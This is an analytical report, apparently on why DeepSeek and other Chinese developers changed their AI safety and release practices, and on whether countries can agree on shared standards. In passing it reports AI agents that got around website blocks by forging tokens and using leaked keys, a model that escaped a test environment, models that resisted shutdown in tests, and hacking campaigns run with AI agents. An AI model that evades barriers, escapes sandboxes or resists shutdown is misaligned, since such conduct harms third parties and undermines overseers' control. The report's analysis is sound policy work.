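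This kind of leverage works on an app but hardly at all on open weights. While the app was unavailable, Koreans could still download R1 and run it on their own computers, which was better for privacy because their prompts stayed on those computers. But if the commission had worried that R1 could help someone build a weapon, removing the app from stores would have left the most dangerous copies, the downloadable ones, in circulation.

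### Italy's privacy and consumer authorities

Italy's data protection authority halted DeepSeek's service in early 2025, partly because of data transfers to China. According to ECC-Net Italia, the Italian office of a European consumer advice network, the company later made corrections and commitments on data protection and could return. ECC-Net Italia does not specify the corrections, so it is unclear how much changed.

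The competition authority, AGCM, which also protects consumers, opened a second case in June 2025. It objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the home page, sign-up page and login page had no such warning. AGCM argued that people need this information to decide whether to use the service.

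According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek first argued that no developer can eliminate hallucinations and that it met its obligations by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources. It also negotiated with the authority. Its lawyers in Milan wrote on 19 September 2025 to present commitments, as the letter in AGCM's *DEEPSEEK/INFORMATIVA SU "ALLUCINAZIONI"* (2025) shows, and the company sent further proposals in November.

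The authority accepted the commitments on 16 December and gave DeepSeek 90 days to carry them out, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported that they are binding. The authority did not fine DeepSeek or find that it had broken the law. If DeepSeek fails to comply, the authority can reopen the case and impose a fine of up to about $11.6 million, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

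The visible changes are a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and clearer information before people sign up, according to AGCM. DeepSeek meant them for people who connect from Italy or write in Italian. In January 2026 the English website still had a shorter warning, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). A company can thus satisfy a national regulator without changing much for other users.

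DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, partly through further training. The authority called this "an experiment in self-correction for AI models". This promise could have wider effects than the warnings, because a model that hallucinates less for Italian users will probably hallucinate less for users elsewhere.

The Korean and Italian cases show that foreign authorities can get DeepSeek to take specific actions within months. But both cases concerned data and warnings to users, not severe harm. A warning that answers may be wrong does not stop anyone from asking for help with a cyberattack. Fewer hallucinations might even make the model more useful to attackers, since they also need correct answers.

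### Scorecards and unanswered questions

The Future of Life Institute relies on bad publicity because it cannot fine a company or remove an app. When Reuters asked about the institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, neither the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai nor the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta immediately answered, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies". The lack of immediate answers is therefore not much reason to think that Chinese companies respond to criticism differently from American ones.

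Z.ai was the most cooperative of the three. The December edition noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, and the company answered the survey for the next edition, but it had still not published a framework by July 2026. This is unsurprising, since a framework could stop a company from releasing a model, while answering a survey takes only a few days of work.

The index is also the clearest example of outsiders pressing DeepSeek to publish a safety framework. Reviewers marked the company down for lacking one in December 2025 and again in July 2026, and its December 2026 policy at least partly meets the demand. But that policy came a year after the first criticism, and by then the company had several other reasons to act. The case that the index influenced DeepSeek would be stronger if the company had cited it, answered the survey or adopted something that only the institute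 had asked for.

Singer made a gentler suggestion in an article on 28 January 2025, arguing that more Chinese companies could join the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and so help build an international consensus. MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list of signatories ten days later, but the article probably had little to do with their decision, since they had almost certainly been discussing joining before it was published.

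Someone asked DeepSeek on GitHub for the name of its crawler, the program that collects web pages for training. Website owners can use the name to recognise the crawler and tell it to stay away. DeepSeek did not reply, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which gave the company no point for this item. Answering would have taken a minute, so the effort involved can't explain the lack of a reply, but DeepSeek faced no consequences for ignoring the request. It may simply have overlooked the question, though a letter from the Italian competition authority would be harder to overlook.

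### Chinese safety organisations as intermediaries

Concordia AI began by publishing a framework that developers could adopt, rather than by making a public demand. It worked with Z.ai and then tested V4-Pro for DeepSeek. About a week after the results came out, DeepSeek published a policy. Its risk areas closely resemble those in the framework, and it reportedly refers to the framework.

This is the best available evidence that a safety organisation influenced what a Chinese developer wrote about severe harm. Concordia had no power over DeepSeek, but it offered a finished framework, testers who knew the subject and a Chinese partnership that officials would not regard as foreign interference. DeepSeek would have needed much longer to do this work alone.

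The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI could also explain the similarities. It also came out in July 2025 and covers nearly the same four areas, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and may have taken the list from the European code, from Concordia or from both. The commissioned test is better evidence of Concordia's influence, because it shows that the two organisations were working together shortly before the policy appeared.

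DeepSeek also seems to have left out the fixed early-warning thresholds and the possibility of stopping a model's development, the parts of the framework that would have restricted it most. Concordia therefore probably had more influence on the policy's language than on the restrictions DeepSeek was willing to accept.

Fangcun AI has less direct influence as a tester because DeepSeek did not commission its October 2026 evaluation. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, described the findings as problems common to large models and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic also work with outside evaluators, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. This tact is understandable for a company that wants developers as customers, but it makes it easier for DeepSeek to leave the problem to the rest of the industry. DeepSeek has not announced a fix for the shutdown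 behaviour Fangcun found.

Other Chinese experts can work through the government, which the China AI Safety and Development Association advises (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. As of June 2025, the association did not seem set up to test models itself. Its members would have to influence developers through official guidance or rules, which makes their influence slow and hard to see.

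Developers also influence the experts. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgments of TC260's 2025 framework list Alibaba and Huawei alongside research laboratories, universities and technical organisations close to the government. Experts can explain a risk to the companies before there is a rule about it, and the companies can argue that a proposed rule is too expensive. Readers cannot tell from the final document alone whose arguments prevailed.

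### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. But in the same essay he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

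Chinese critics mostly attacked Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper open-weight competitors. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said companies gain political importance and a higher valuation by making AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, saw a contradiction between asking China to cooperate and trying to hold it back. All three spoke to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times for its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*.

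In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026), Global Times also accused the American companies of hypocrisy because they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

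State newspapers choose experts who agree with them, so these articles are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion. The views of a DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models are better evidence of how developers think, although he is only one person and did not speak for the company. He rejected the slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relayed a Nikkei Asia report. If only a few American companies had the best models, they could raise prices or cut off customers in China.

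The distrust has some basis. Amodei wrote that his measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Relations were already bad because in February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. The critics' arguments explain why Chinese developers would not accept Amodei's plan, but they do not show that the risks he described are small, even if his warning was self-interested.

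Chinese developers, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, released 16 models in one month around the time of the appeal. NDTV Profit saw this as a sign of how little they thought of slowing down, but 16 is not obviously a surge. SemiAnalysis' count of 857 models since 2021 averages between 12 and 13 a month, though the two counts probably differ in what they include. DeepSeek had also planned to move customers to V4.1-Flash two days after the essay, so it must have finished that model before Amodei published the essay.

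So far there is no sign that any Chinese developer slowed down because of the appeal. The engineer's comments and the political reaction are better evidence that none did than the number of releases, because a slowdown would show up later, in training runs that companies postponed or made smaller, and outsiders rarely see those.

Amodei also had nothing to offer Chinese companies in return for slowing down. The Korean commission could leave DeepSeek alone once it obeyed the law, but Amodei wanted the chip restrictions as part of the same plan, so a Chinese company that slowed down could not expect more chips. It also could not count on the Americans to slow down, because President Trump opposed the idea, as DonanımHaber's *Çin’den yapay zekada yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt* reported.

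Opposition to the slowdown left room for other safety work. China's Foreign Ministry criticised "fear-mongering", but that weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called for faster work on systems to control AI risks. China Daily also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. DeepSeek and Moonshot were due to brief the UN Security Council on AI risks on 23 September, according to Báo Gia Lai's *AI trở thành vấn đề an ninh quốc tế*. A month later Moonshot released a model after removing some hacking material from its training data, a far smaller burden than a slowdown would have been.

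### Which demands worked

The cases look like this side by side:

| Critic | Leverage | Demand | Cost to the developer | Result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referees for Nature, a British journal | Could block publication | Clearer account of R1's training data and safety | Low | DeepSeek added the details | Strong |
| South Korea's privacy authority | Access to users, fines | Stop certain data transfers and delete the data | Low | DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts | Strong |
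| Italy's competition authority | Fines | Clear warnings about hallucinations | Low | Warnings in Italian | Strong |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | Bad publicity | Publish a safety framework | Moderate | DeepSeek published a policy a year later | Weak |
| GitHub user, nationality unknown | None | Name of the web crawler | Almost none | No reply | None |
| Concordia AI, China | Expertise and good contacts | Adopt its framework | Moderate if adopted in part | DeepSeek adopted similar risk areas | Moderate |
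| Dario Amodei, United States | None over Chinese companies | Slow down development | Very high | No known slowdown | None |

Leverage seems to matter most. DeepSeek responded within months to all three critics who could withhold something from it, and each got a change. The GitHub question suggests that a precise, easily met demand is not enough by itself. Such a demand probably helps, though, because a company can hardly claim to have put a warning on its login page when it hasn't. DeepSeek would have had many easy ways to comply with a vaguer demand to "take safety seriously".

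Foreign critics got the three clearest changes, so a critic's nationality matters less than one might expect. DeepSeek did not treat the Italian authority as an enemy. The authority also accepted commitments from Mistral, a French company, which made it harder to see the case as an attack on China. Amodei, by contrast, combined his appeal with measures against Chinese companies. Being Chinese probably helped Concordia mainly by making close cooperation easier. No foreign organisation is in quite the same position, so it is hard to separate the effect of Concordia's nationality from that of its skills.

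Seven cases are very few, and five of them concern only DeepSeek, which may not be typical. A more serious problem is that leverage and easy requests nearly always occurred together. The referees and regulators had power over DeepSeek and asked for things that were easy to do, whereas Amodei had no power and asked for something extremely demanding. DeepSeek may have given in to the regulators because they were strong, because obeying them took so little effort, or for both reasons. Only the GitHub question separates the two factors, and one unanswered message is too little evidence to support a theory.

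The public cases may also be unrepresentative. Regulators and journals publish their decisions, but a private conversation that persuades a developer to delay a model may leave no record, so advocates could have more influence than these examples suggest. Their success rate could just as well be lower, because companies have little reason to reveal the requests they refused.

Most importantly, no critic with real leverage had demanded an expensive measure against severe harm. A much better test would be for a large market to admit a developer's hosted services only after an outside laboratory had tested its open models for biological misuse with their refusals removed. DeepSeek would then have to decide whether access to that market was worth testing its models and perhaps withholding one. It has not faced this choice in Korea or Italy, where it only had to give up some user data and show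 a short notice below the chat window.

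## Why Chinese developers tightened their release practices in 2026

Between August and December 2026, five Chinese developers became more careful about releasing models. Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba each limited a model's hacking skills or held back its weights, and DeepSeek set conditions for publishing weights in future. The most likely reason is that their models had become much better at hacking while the state was preparing new controls. Safety advocates probably had little influence on the first measures, but more on the risk categories and tests that companies later adopted.

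| Month | Company measures | State signals | Incidents | Outside tests and criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 14 Aug: Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 and delays the weights for security work | State security ministry warns about escaped agents | Security company reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment | 25 Aug: researchers call DeepSeek the favourite model of Chinese hackers |
| September | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash with open weights | 1 Sept: internet regulator warns of models attacking real systems; TC260 publishes framework 3.0 | 10–15 Sept: hacker uses DeepSeek and Kimi models against up to 100 organisations | 12 Sept: Amodei calls for a slowdown; Concordia works with Z.ai |
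| October | ByteDance announces a safety unit; 24 Oct: Moonshot announces cyber cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 Oct: draft export controls | Until 8 Oct: Tencent's test agents try to get around a website's blocks; from 17 Oct: hackers use a DeepSeek model in 14 countries | Anthropic criticises GLM-5.3; Fangcun tests V4.1-Flash; Cohere complains about Qwen |
| November | 4 Nov: Tencent announces Hy4 with limited cyber training; 16 Nov: Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max closed; Z.ai holds back GLM-5.4's weights | 3 Nov: planning agency promises safety standards; 15 Nov: consultation on export controls ends | | Alice and Fangcun review Hy4; 25 Nov: Concordia publishes its test of V4-Pro |
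| December | 3 Dec: DeepSeek publishes its release policy | 6 Dec: police publish inspection results | | |

### The attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked spying group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The report covers the 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies (Help Net Security, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, 2026).

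The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. It ran mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator stayed in charge and stepped in at decision points, so this was misuse, not loss of control.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports about 140, a figure that CrowdStrike gave the news site CyberScoop and that includes break-ins it considers likely but has not confirmed. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so the lower number is safer to rely on.

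ARTEX can run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek's, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, so the group may not have needed DeepSeek. It is unclear whether the group used DeepSeek's hosted service or a downloaded copy of the model. If it used the service, a stricter policy on releasing weights would have made no difference. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

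### The hacker with an $8,000 budget

A smaller campaign cost only about $8,000, Gambit Security estimated. The company found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used agents to attack up to 100 organisations between 10 and 15 September. The hacker got into at least 30 websites and reached the data of more than 600,000 credit cards, according to El Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة*.

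The hacker used models from DeepSeek and Moonshot as well as an older version of Anthropic's closed model Claude, so closed weights alone did not prevent the misuse.

### Tencent's agents and the zoo entrances

Between 28 September and 8 October, agents on Tencent's servers made more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything, and their tasks were harmless, such as finding out which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. But when Amap blocked them, many looked for a way around the block. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* describes how they ran code through a public security scanner, tried to forge the tokens Amap uses to recognise real browsers, and used access keys they found online.

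Most attempts failed, but one leaked key returned real map data, and someone else may have had to pay for those requests. The damage was tiny compared with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, but in both cases the agents treated getting past a barrier as part of the task.

Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers who had met at an AI hackathon, discovered the activity and published a first account on 4 October, while the agents were still running. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, the group at first thought Tencent's own Hunyuan models were probably responsible. On 16 October, two days after a fuller report, Tencent replied that it had been evaluating other companies' models, that the agents' behaviour was unintended, and that it was strengthening its network controls and monitoring. According to The Indian Express'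 *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, this is apparently the first such incident that a major Chinese company has acknowledged.

TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the researchers could not establish which models the agents had used. Tencent had an interest in blaming models other than its own, but its explanation is plausible. Whichever models they used, Tencent was running the test and should have limited the agents' internet access.

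### What each explanation predicts

If a cause was important, it should help explain when companies acted, which risks they chose and who went first:

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected risk area | Expected first mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from safety advocates | Soon after criticism or a proposal | All severe risks | A company that advocates criticise or work with |
| Export controls | Around 16 October | Hacking, escape from tests and self-copying | Moonshot or Alibaba, because of their models' size |
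| Hacking incidents | Soon after attacks became public | Hacking | DeepSeek |
| Commercial interest | When a company has a strong model to sell or needs investors | None in particular | Alibaba, because of its cloud business |
| The developers' own view of the danger | When a new model improves sharply | The field in which it improved | The company that sees the improvement first |

These predictions are rough, and several causes can work together. For instance, a company already worried about its model may act only after an official asks about it. But the table makes it harder to credit a cause with every measure that followed it.

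### DeepSeek had the incidents but moved last

Hackers were using DeepSeek's models well before August. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reported that in June researchers found servers on which attackers had used DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Anthropic's coding tool against governments and financial companies. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 31 July 2026) described another Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek against Asian organisations.

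By late August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 considered DeepSeek Chinese hackers' favourite model. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said it was fairly powerful and had "very low cyber guardrails". The firm had not recorded any incidents involving Moonshot's Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

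Incidents do not appear to have been the main cause, because Z.ai acted before DeepSeek. Z.ai is not known to have had an incident comparable to DeepSeek's, yet it had already delayed GLM-5.3 when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with open weights in September. DeepSeek did not publish its policy until December.

CrowdStrike's report came five days after Moonshot announced its cuts, so it cannot have caused them. It also came only six days before Tencent released Hy4, too late to shape the model's training. But it could have influenced DeepSeek, which had five weeks to respond, and the attacks gave the company an obvious reason to think about hacking.

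The September campaign is a more plausible influence on Moonshot, since the hacker used a Kimi model and the news came out about a month before the cuts. A month is little time, though, to change two stages of training and test the result. Incidents in general, including those at American developers and Kimi K3's own escape from a test, probably made all the companies more cautious, but the evidence does not tie any measure to a single attack.

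### The export draft explains some of the autumn

Ding and Anderson presented the reduced cyber skills of recent Chinese models as following the government's proposal to ban exports of such technology. The changes at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba did come after the proposal. But Z.ai announced its security review of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, nine weeks before the proposal, so the proposal cannot have caused the whole change unless Z.ai knew about it long in advance.

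The short intervals are also a problem. Moonshot announced its cuts only eight days after the draft, so it must have decided on them before the draft appeared. Tencent had 19 days, which is also very little time for a new model.

The companies may have heard about the plans privately. Large Chinese developers have helped write other AI rules, so officials could well have consulted them on this one. The internet regulator and TC260 also gave public warnings in September. General state pressure is therefore a better explanation than the published draft, though it is harder to test because private conversations can't be dated.

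The draft's proposed ban on AI that writes malicious code gives developers a strong reason to weaken their models' ability to do so. It gives them less reason to keep weights closed, because open-source exports could proceed almost as soon as a company reported them, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. The exemption for public technology even gives developers a reason to release models quickly.

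Moonshot's behaviour fits both incentives, because it cut cyber data and then published the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model during the consultation. Alibaba, whose model also exceeded the draft's two-trillion limit, kept its weights closed, possibly as a precaution because the rules could still change. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba had said in September it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, so it has more to lose than most developers from a dispute over licences.

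The draft is a weaker explanation in DeepSeek's case. As of October, none of its models exceeded two trillion parameters, although ChinaTalk expected its next ones to do so. The draft also has no known provisions on harmful manipulation or on AI that helps make chemical and biological weapons, both of which DeepSeek's policy covers. Loss of control is a partial exception, because the proposed ban includes AI that escapes test environments or copies itself. The ministry also named loss of control as a risk that countries should deal with together. A company worried about the draft might test for those two abilities, but the draft would give it little reason to test whether its model resists shutdown.

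The final rules may provide better evidence of Moonshot's motives. If officials drop the ban on cyber skills and Moonshot still removes cyber data from its next model, fear of export controls was probably not its main motive.

### Commercial interest explains closed weights better than weaker models

DeepSeek has the same commercial reason as Alibaba to keep its weights private. Inc. Russia, a business publication, pointed out that if DeepSeek kept its strongest models closed, corporate customers would depend more on its cloud service. But DeepSeek would gain most if its rivals closed their weights too, because customers could otherwise switch to the rivals' open models.

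Overseas customers give Chinese developers reasons both to tighten their releases and to keep offering open weights. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud services, where a reputation for helping hackers could become a serious problem. But many foreign customers want weights that nobody can take away from them. In June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models. The department later lifted the restrictions, but the episode made downloadable models look safer to buyers outside the United States. Boston 25 News mentions the episode in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

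Chinese companies may have begun to say more about safety to reassure investors. In September 2025 DIGITIMES reported that they kept risk findings quiet partly to protect market confidence. Sarah Sun, head of the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, said that American companies' risk reports, by contrast, also help them raise money. By October 2026 Moonshot had closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to NDTV Profit. A public policy on severe risks would reassure investors who fear that regulators might suddenly block a model.

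This is a plausible reason for DeepSeek to publish a document in December. It would not explain why Moonshot made its model worse at exploits, which has no obvious benefit for sales. It would also not explain why the early measures focused on cyber risks, since investors and customers care about data leaks, copyright and political trouble too.

Z.ai's measures came with heavy marketing, and a developer that warns its model is unusually good at hacking is also advertising it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 alongside a service that scans code for flaws, and claimed that the model came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding them. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified these results. Z.ai argued that small security teams should also have such tools, which is a fair argument but also serves its commercial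 interest in selling them.

### The models had become better at hacking

Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber skills had improved faster than expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. The model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, although the underlying model had not changed. In tests with Chinese security teams, Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Finding so many flaws gave Z.ai a good reason to delay releasing the weights, regardless of what officials or advocates thought.

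Moonshot gave a similar account of Kimi's hacking skill in October, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu warned in November that models were becoming capable of harm. These are the companies' own explanations, and any company would prefer to say it acted out of responsibility. But Moonshot also published figures, which it could easily have withheld, showing that its cuts had only a modest effect.

This explanation fits the first measures best. Z.ai acted when its model improved, and its measures addressed the skill that had improved. Moonshot did the same two months later. The explanation also accounts for why nearly all the early measures concerned cyber risks. When a model finds a flaw in a real program, its developer has concrete evidence of danger, but nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist release a pathogen.

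DeepSeek is again the main exception. In Moonshot's test, V4.1-Flash was much better at exploits than the model that had worried Z.ai, yet DeepSeek is not known to have reduced the model's cyber skills or delayed the release of its weights. Greater capability makes a company more careful only if someone there measures it, considers it dangerous and has enough authority to delay a release.

DeepSeek may have worried more about its models' behaviour than about their skills. Its September disclosure about agents in its training system and the shutdown tests by Fangcun and Concordia explain the loss-of-control part of the December policy much better than hacking incidents do. Actualno called the policy a direct result of models' growing independence and TC260's September framework. Both probably contributed, but "direct" is too strong without evidence from inside the company.

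### Advocates came late to the first decisions

Pressure from safety advocates was probably not the main cause. Advocates had asked for safety frameworks and published tests long before August 2026, but Chinese companies began by focusing on their models' hacking skills, and only DeepSeek followed with anything like a framework. Z.ai's known work with Concordia on its GLM models took place in September, after the company had delayed GLM-5.3. Earlier conversations may have had some effect, but there is no public record of them.

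Criticism may have had more influence on Z.ai's next release. Around the end of September, Anthropic published tests in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks and researchers could weaken its refusals while keeping most of its ordinary skills, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it had an interest in making open weights look dangerous. In November, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.4 without giving a release date, a longer delay than the two weeks it had planned for GLM-5.3. The longer delay could be a response to the criticism, but Z.ai had started hardening its models before Anthropic complained, and a stronger model would need more work anyway.

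The Swarmchasers' reports are the best example of outsiders getting a company to act that autumn. Tencent acknowledged the problem within two weeks of the first report and promised specific controls. The researchers had no power over Tencent, but they had public records of the agents' requests, which made the behaviour difficult to deny. Tencent might have noticed the problem on its own, though it apparently had not stopped the agents before the first report. The promised fix would take little effort, and it applies to the company's test environment, not the release of its models.

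### Acting at all, and choosing how

There is stronger evidence that advocates influenced the form of the measures. Hackers and the export draft gave DeepSeek reasons to cover cyberattacks, escapes from test environments and perhaps self-copying. But no known incident involving a Chinese model had made biological threats or manipulation urgent.

Manipulation is the category that reveals the most about DeepSeek's sources, because OpenAI had already stopped tracking it separately. DeepSeek most likely took it from Concordia's framework or the European code, although the Chinese state's concern with public opinion may have made it an easy choice.

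Others had also already proposed setting different conditions for different open models. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026), published ten months before DeepSeek's policy, argued against treating release as a choice between fully open and fully closed and discussed tiered release. DeepSeek's three levels resemble this approach, but similar ideas had circulated for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone at DeepSeek had read the paper.

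Advocates contributed more clearly to outside testing. A company worried about its model can test it privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025, but the outside reviews of V4-Pro and Hy4 needed evaluators with tests ready to use, and advocates had spent years building them. Cheng Yuan of Concordia said that the independence of third parties was "key in raising trust in evaluation results", according to Stan. Concordia has a commercial interest in saying this, but DeepSeek gave up its right to change the findings, which suggests that it wanted that trust.

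Outsiders had much less influence on Moonshot's cuts. The company chose the data, wrote the exploit test and decided that staying behind the best closed models was safe enough. Evaluators could have proposed a stricter standard, such as a fixed limit on how many exploit tasks an open model may solve, but Moonshot had already built the model to its own standard.

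## Whether China and other countries can agree on safety standards

Moonshot, DeepSeek and OpenAI each decide for themselves how dangerous a model they may release. A common standard would require companies and governments to name the same risks, test for them in the same way, agree on how much risk is too much, and check that everyone complies. China and Western countries have mostly taken the first step and part of the second, but have hardly begun the other two.

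| Step | How far it has gone | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Governments and developers name nearly the same severe risks | Naming a risk commits nobody to test for it |
| Shared test methods | Testers use some of the same benchmarks, under different conditions | Secrecy about cyber skills, and no joint testing body that includes China |
| Shared thresholds | Scientists have agreed on general red lines, but companies and governments use different limits | A limit could block somebody's next model |
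| Verified compliance | Outsiders can test published weights | Neither country lets the other inspect unreleased models |

### Words are the easy part

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and mentioned cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control. Companies have since adopted this vocabulary, and DeepSeek's policy lists nearly the same risks as the EU's code of practice.

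Agreement came easily because it required so little. A company that lists loss of control as a risk can still choose how to test for it, or not test at all. If one official uses "AI safety" to refer to political content and another uses it to refer to pathogens, they may not notice the difference until they have to choose a test.

### Why common tests come before common limits

Moonshot gave its models three attempts at each task in its exploit test, and UK AISI gave models five at its short cyber tasks. If both had used the same tasks, a model with a 20% chance of success on every attempt would have solved about 49% of them in Moonshot's three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and about 67% in UK AISI's five (1 − 0.8⁵). If China and the UK had agreed that no open model may solve more than half the tasks, that model would be legal in China and banned in the UK, even though both testers had been honest.

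The testers would also have to agree on how much computing power a model gets, which tools it may use and whether to train away its refusals before testing. This is mostly technical work, and some of it has happened without a treaty. Moonshot reports scores on ExploitBench, which the British and American institutes also use. Fangcun and Concordia ran shutdown tests similar to those that the American group Palisade Research made well known in 2025.

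Official cooperation is further behind. Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, but China was not among them. The network's members have tested the same models together to find out why laboratories get different results, which is work a common standard needs.

### Who could write a standard

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China abroad, but its members, such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, employ the people who run tests. A foreign institute could discuss risks with the association, but it would need a separate arrangement with one of these members to compare tests or test a model together.

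American institutes also face export controls when working with some Chinese organisations. In early 2025 the US government put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on its Entity List, so Americans need a licence to supply them with controlled technology. American institutes can still share published test methods with them, but may need a licence to share non-public test software, and the best cyber tests are often non-public.

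Scientists can agree on more than governments can because they commit only themselves. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could check.

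The Beijing list went further towards shared thresholds than anything the two governments had signed. But it gives no way to measure the behaviour it forbids, so two people who both accept it could disagree about whether V4-Pro's resistance to shutdown in Concordia's test crosses a line. The list was probably more useful as a draft for others to build on. The framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab and China's draft export controls came later and cover some of the same dangers, though both surely had other sources too.

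Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents it as a response to countries that feel shut out of decisions about AI. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Such partnerships seem better suited to spreading Chinese technology than to restricting it, and an organisation without the United States could set limits for only some frontier developers. Its members could still help, for example by asking for test results before they adopt a Chinese model.

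The Chinese and American national standards bodies already each have a vote on the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which write international technical standards. A draft standard passes if two thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and keep records.

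An auditor can certify that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, but the company chooses its own risk criteria. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one publishes a model the other would keep closed. The committee would be a good place to define terms and draft test procedures. It is less suited to setting limits on capability, because a standard often takes about three years to write and developers release stronger models every few months.

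### What Washington and Beijing have announced

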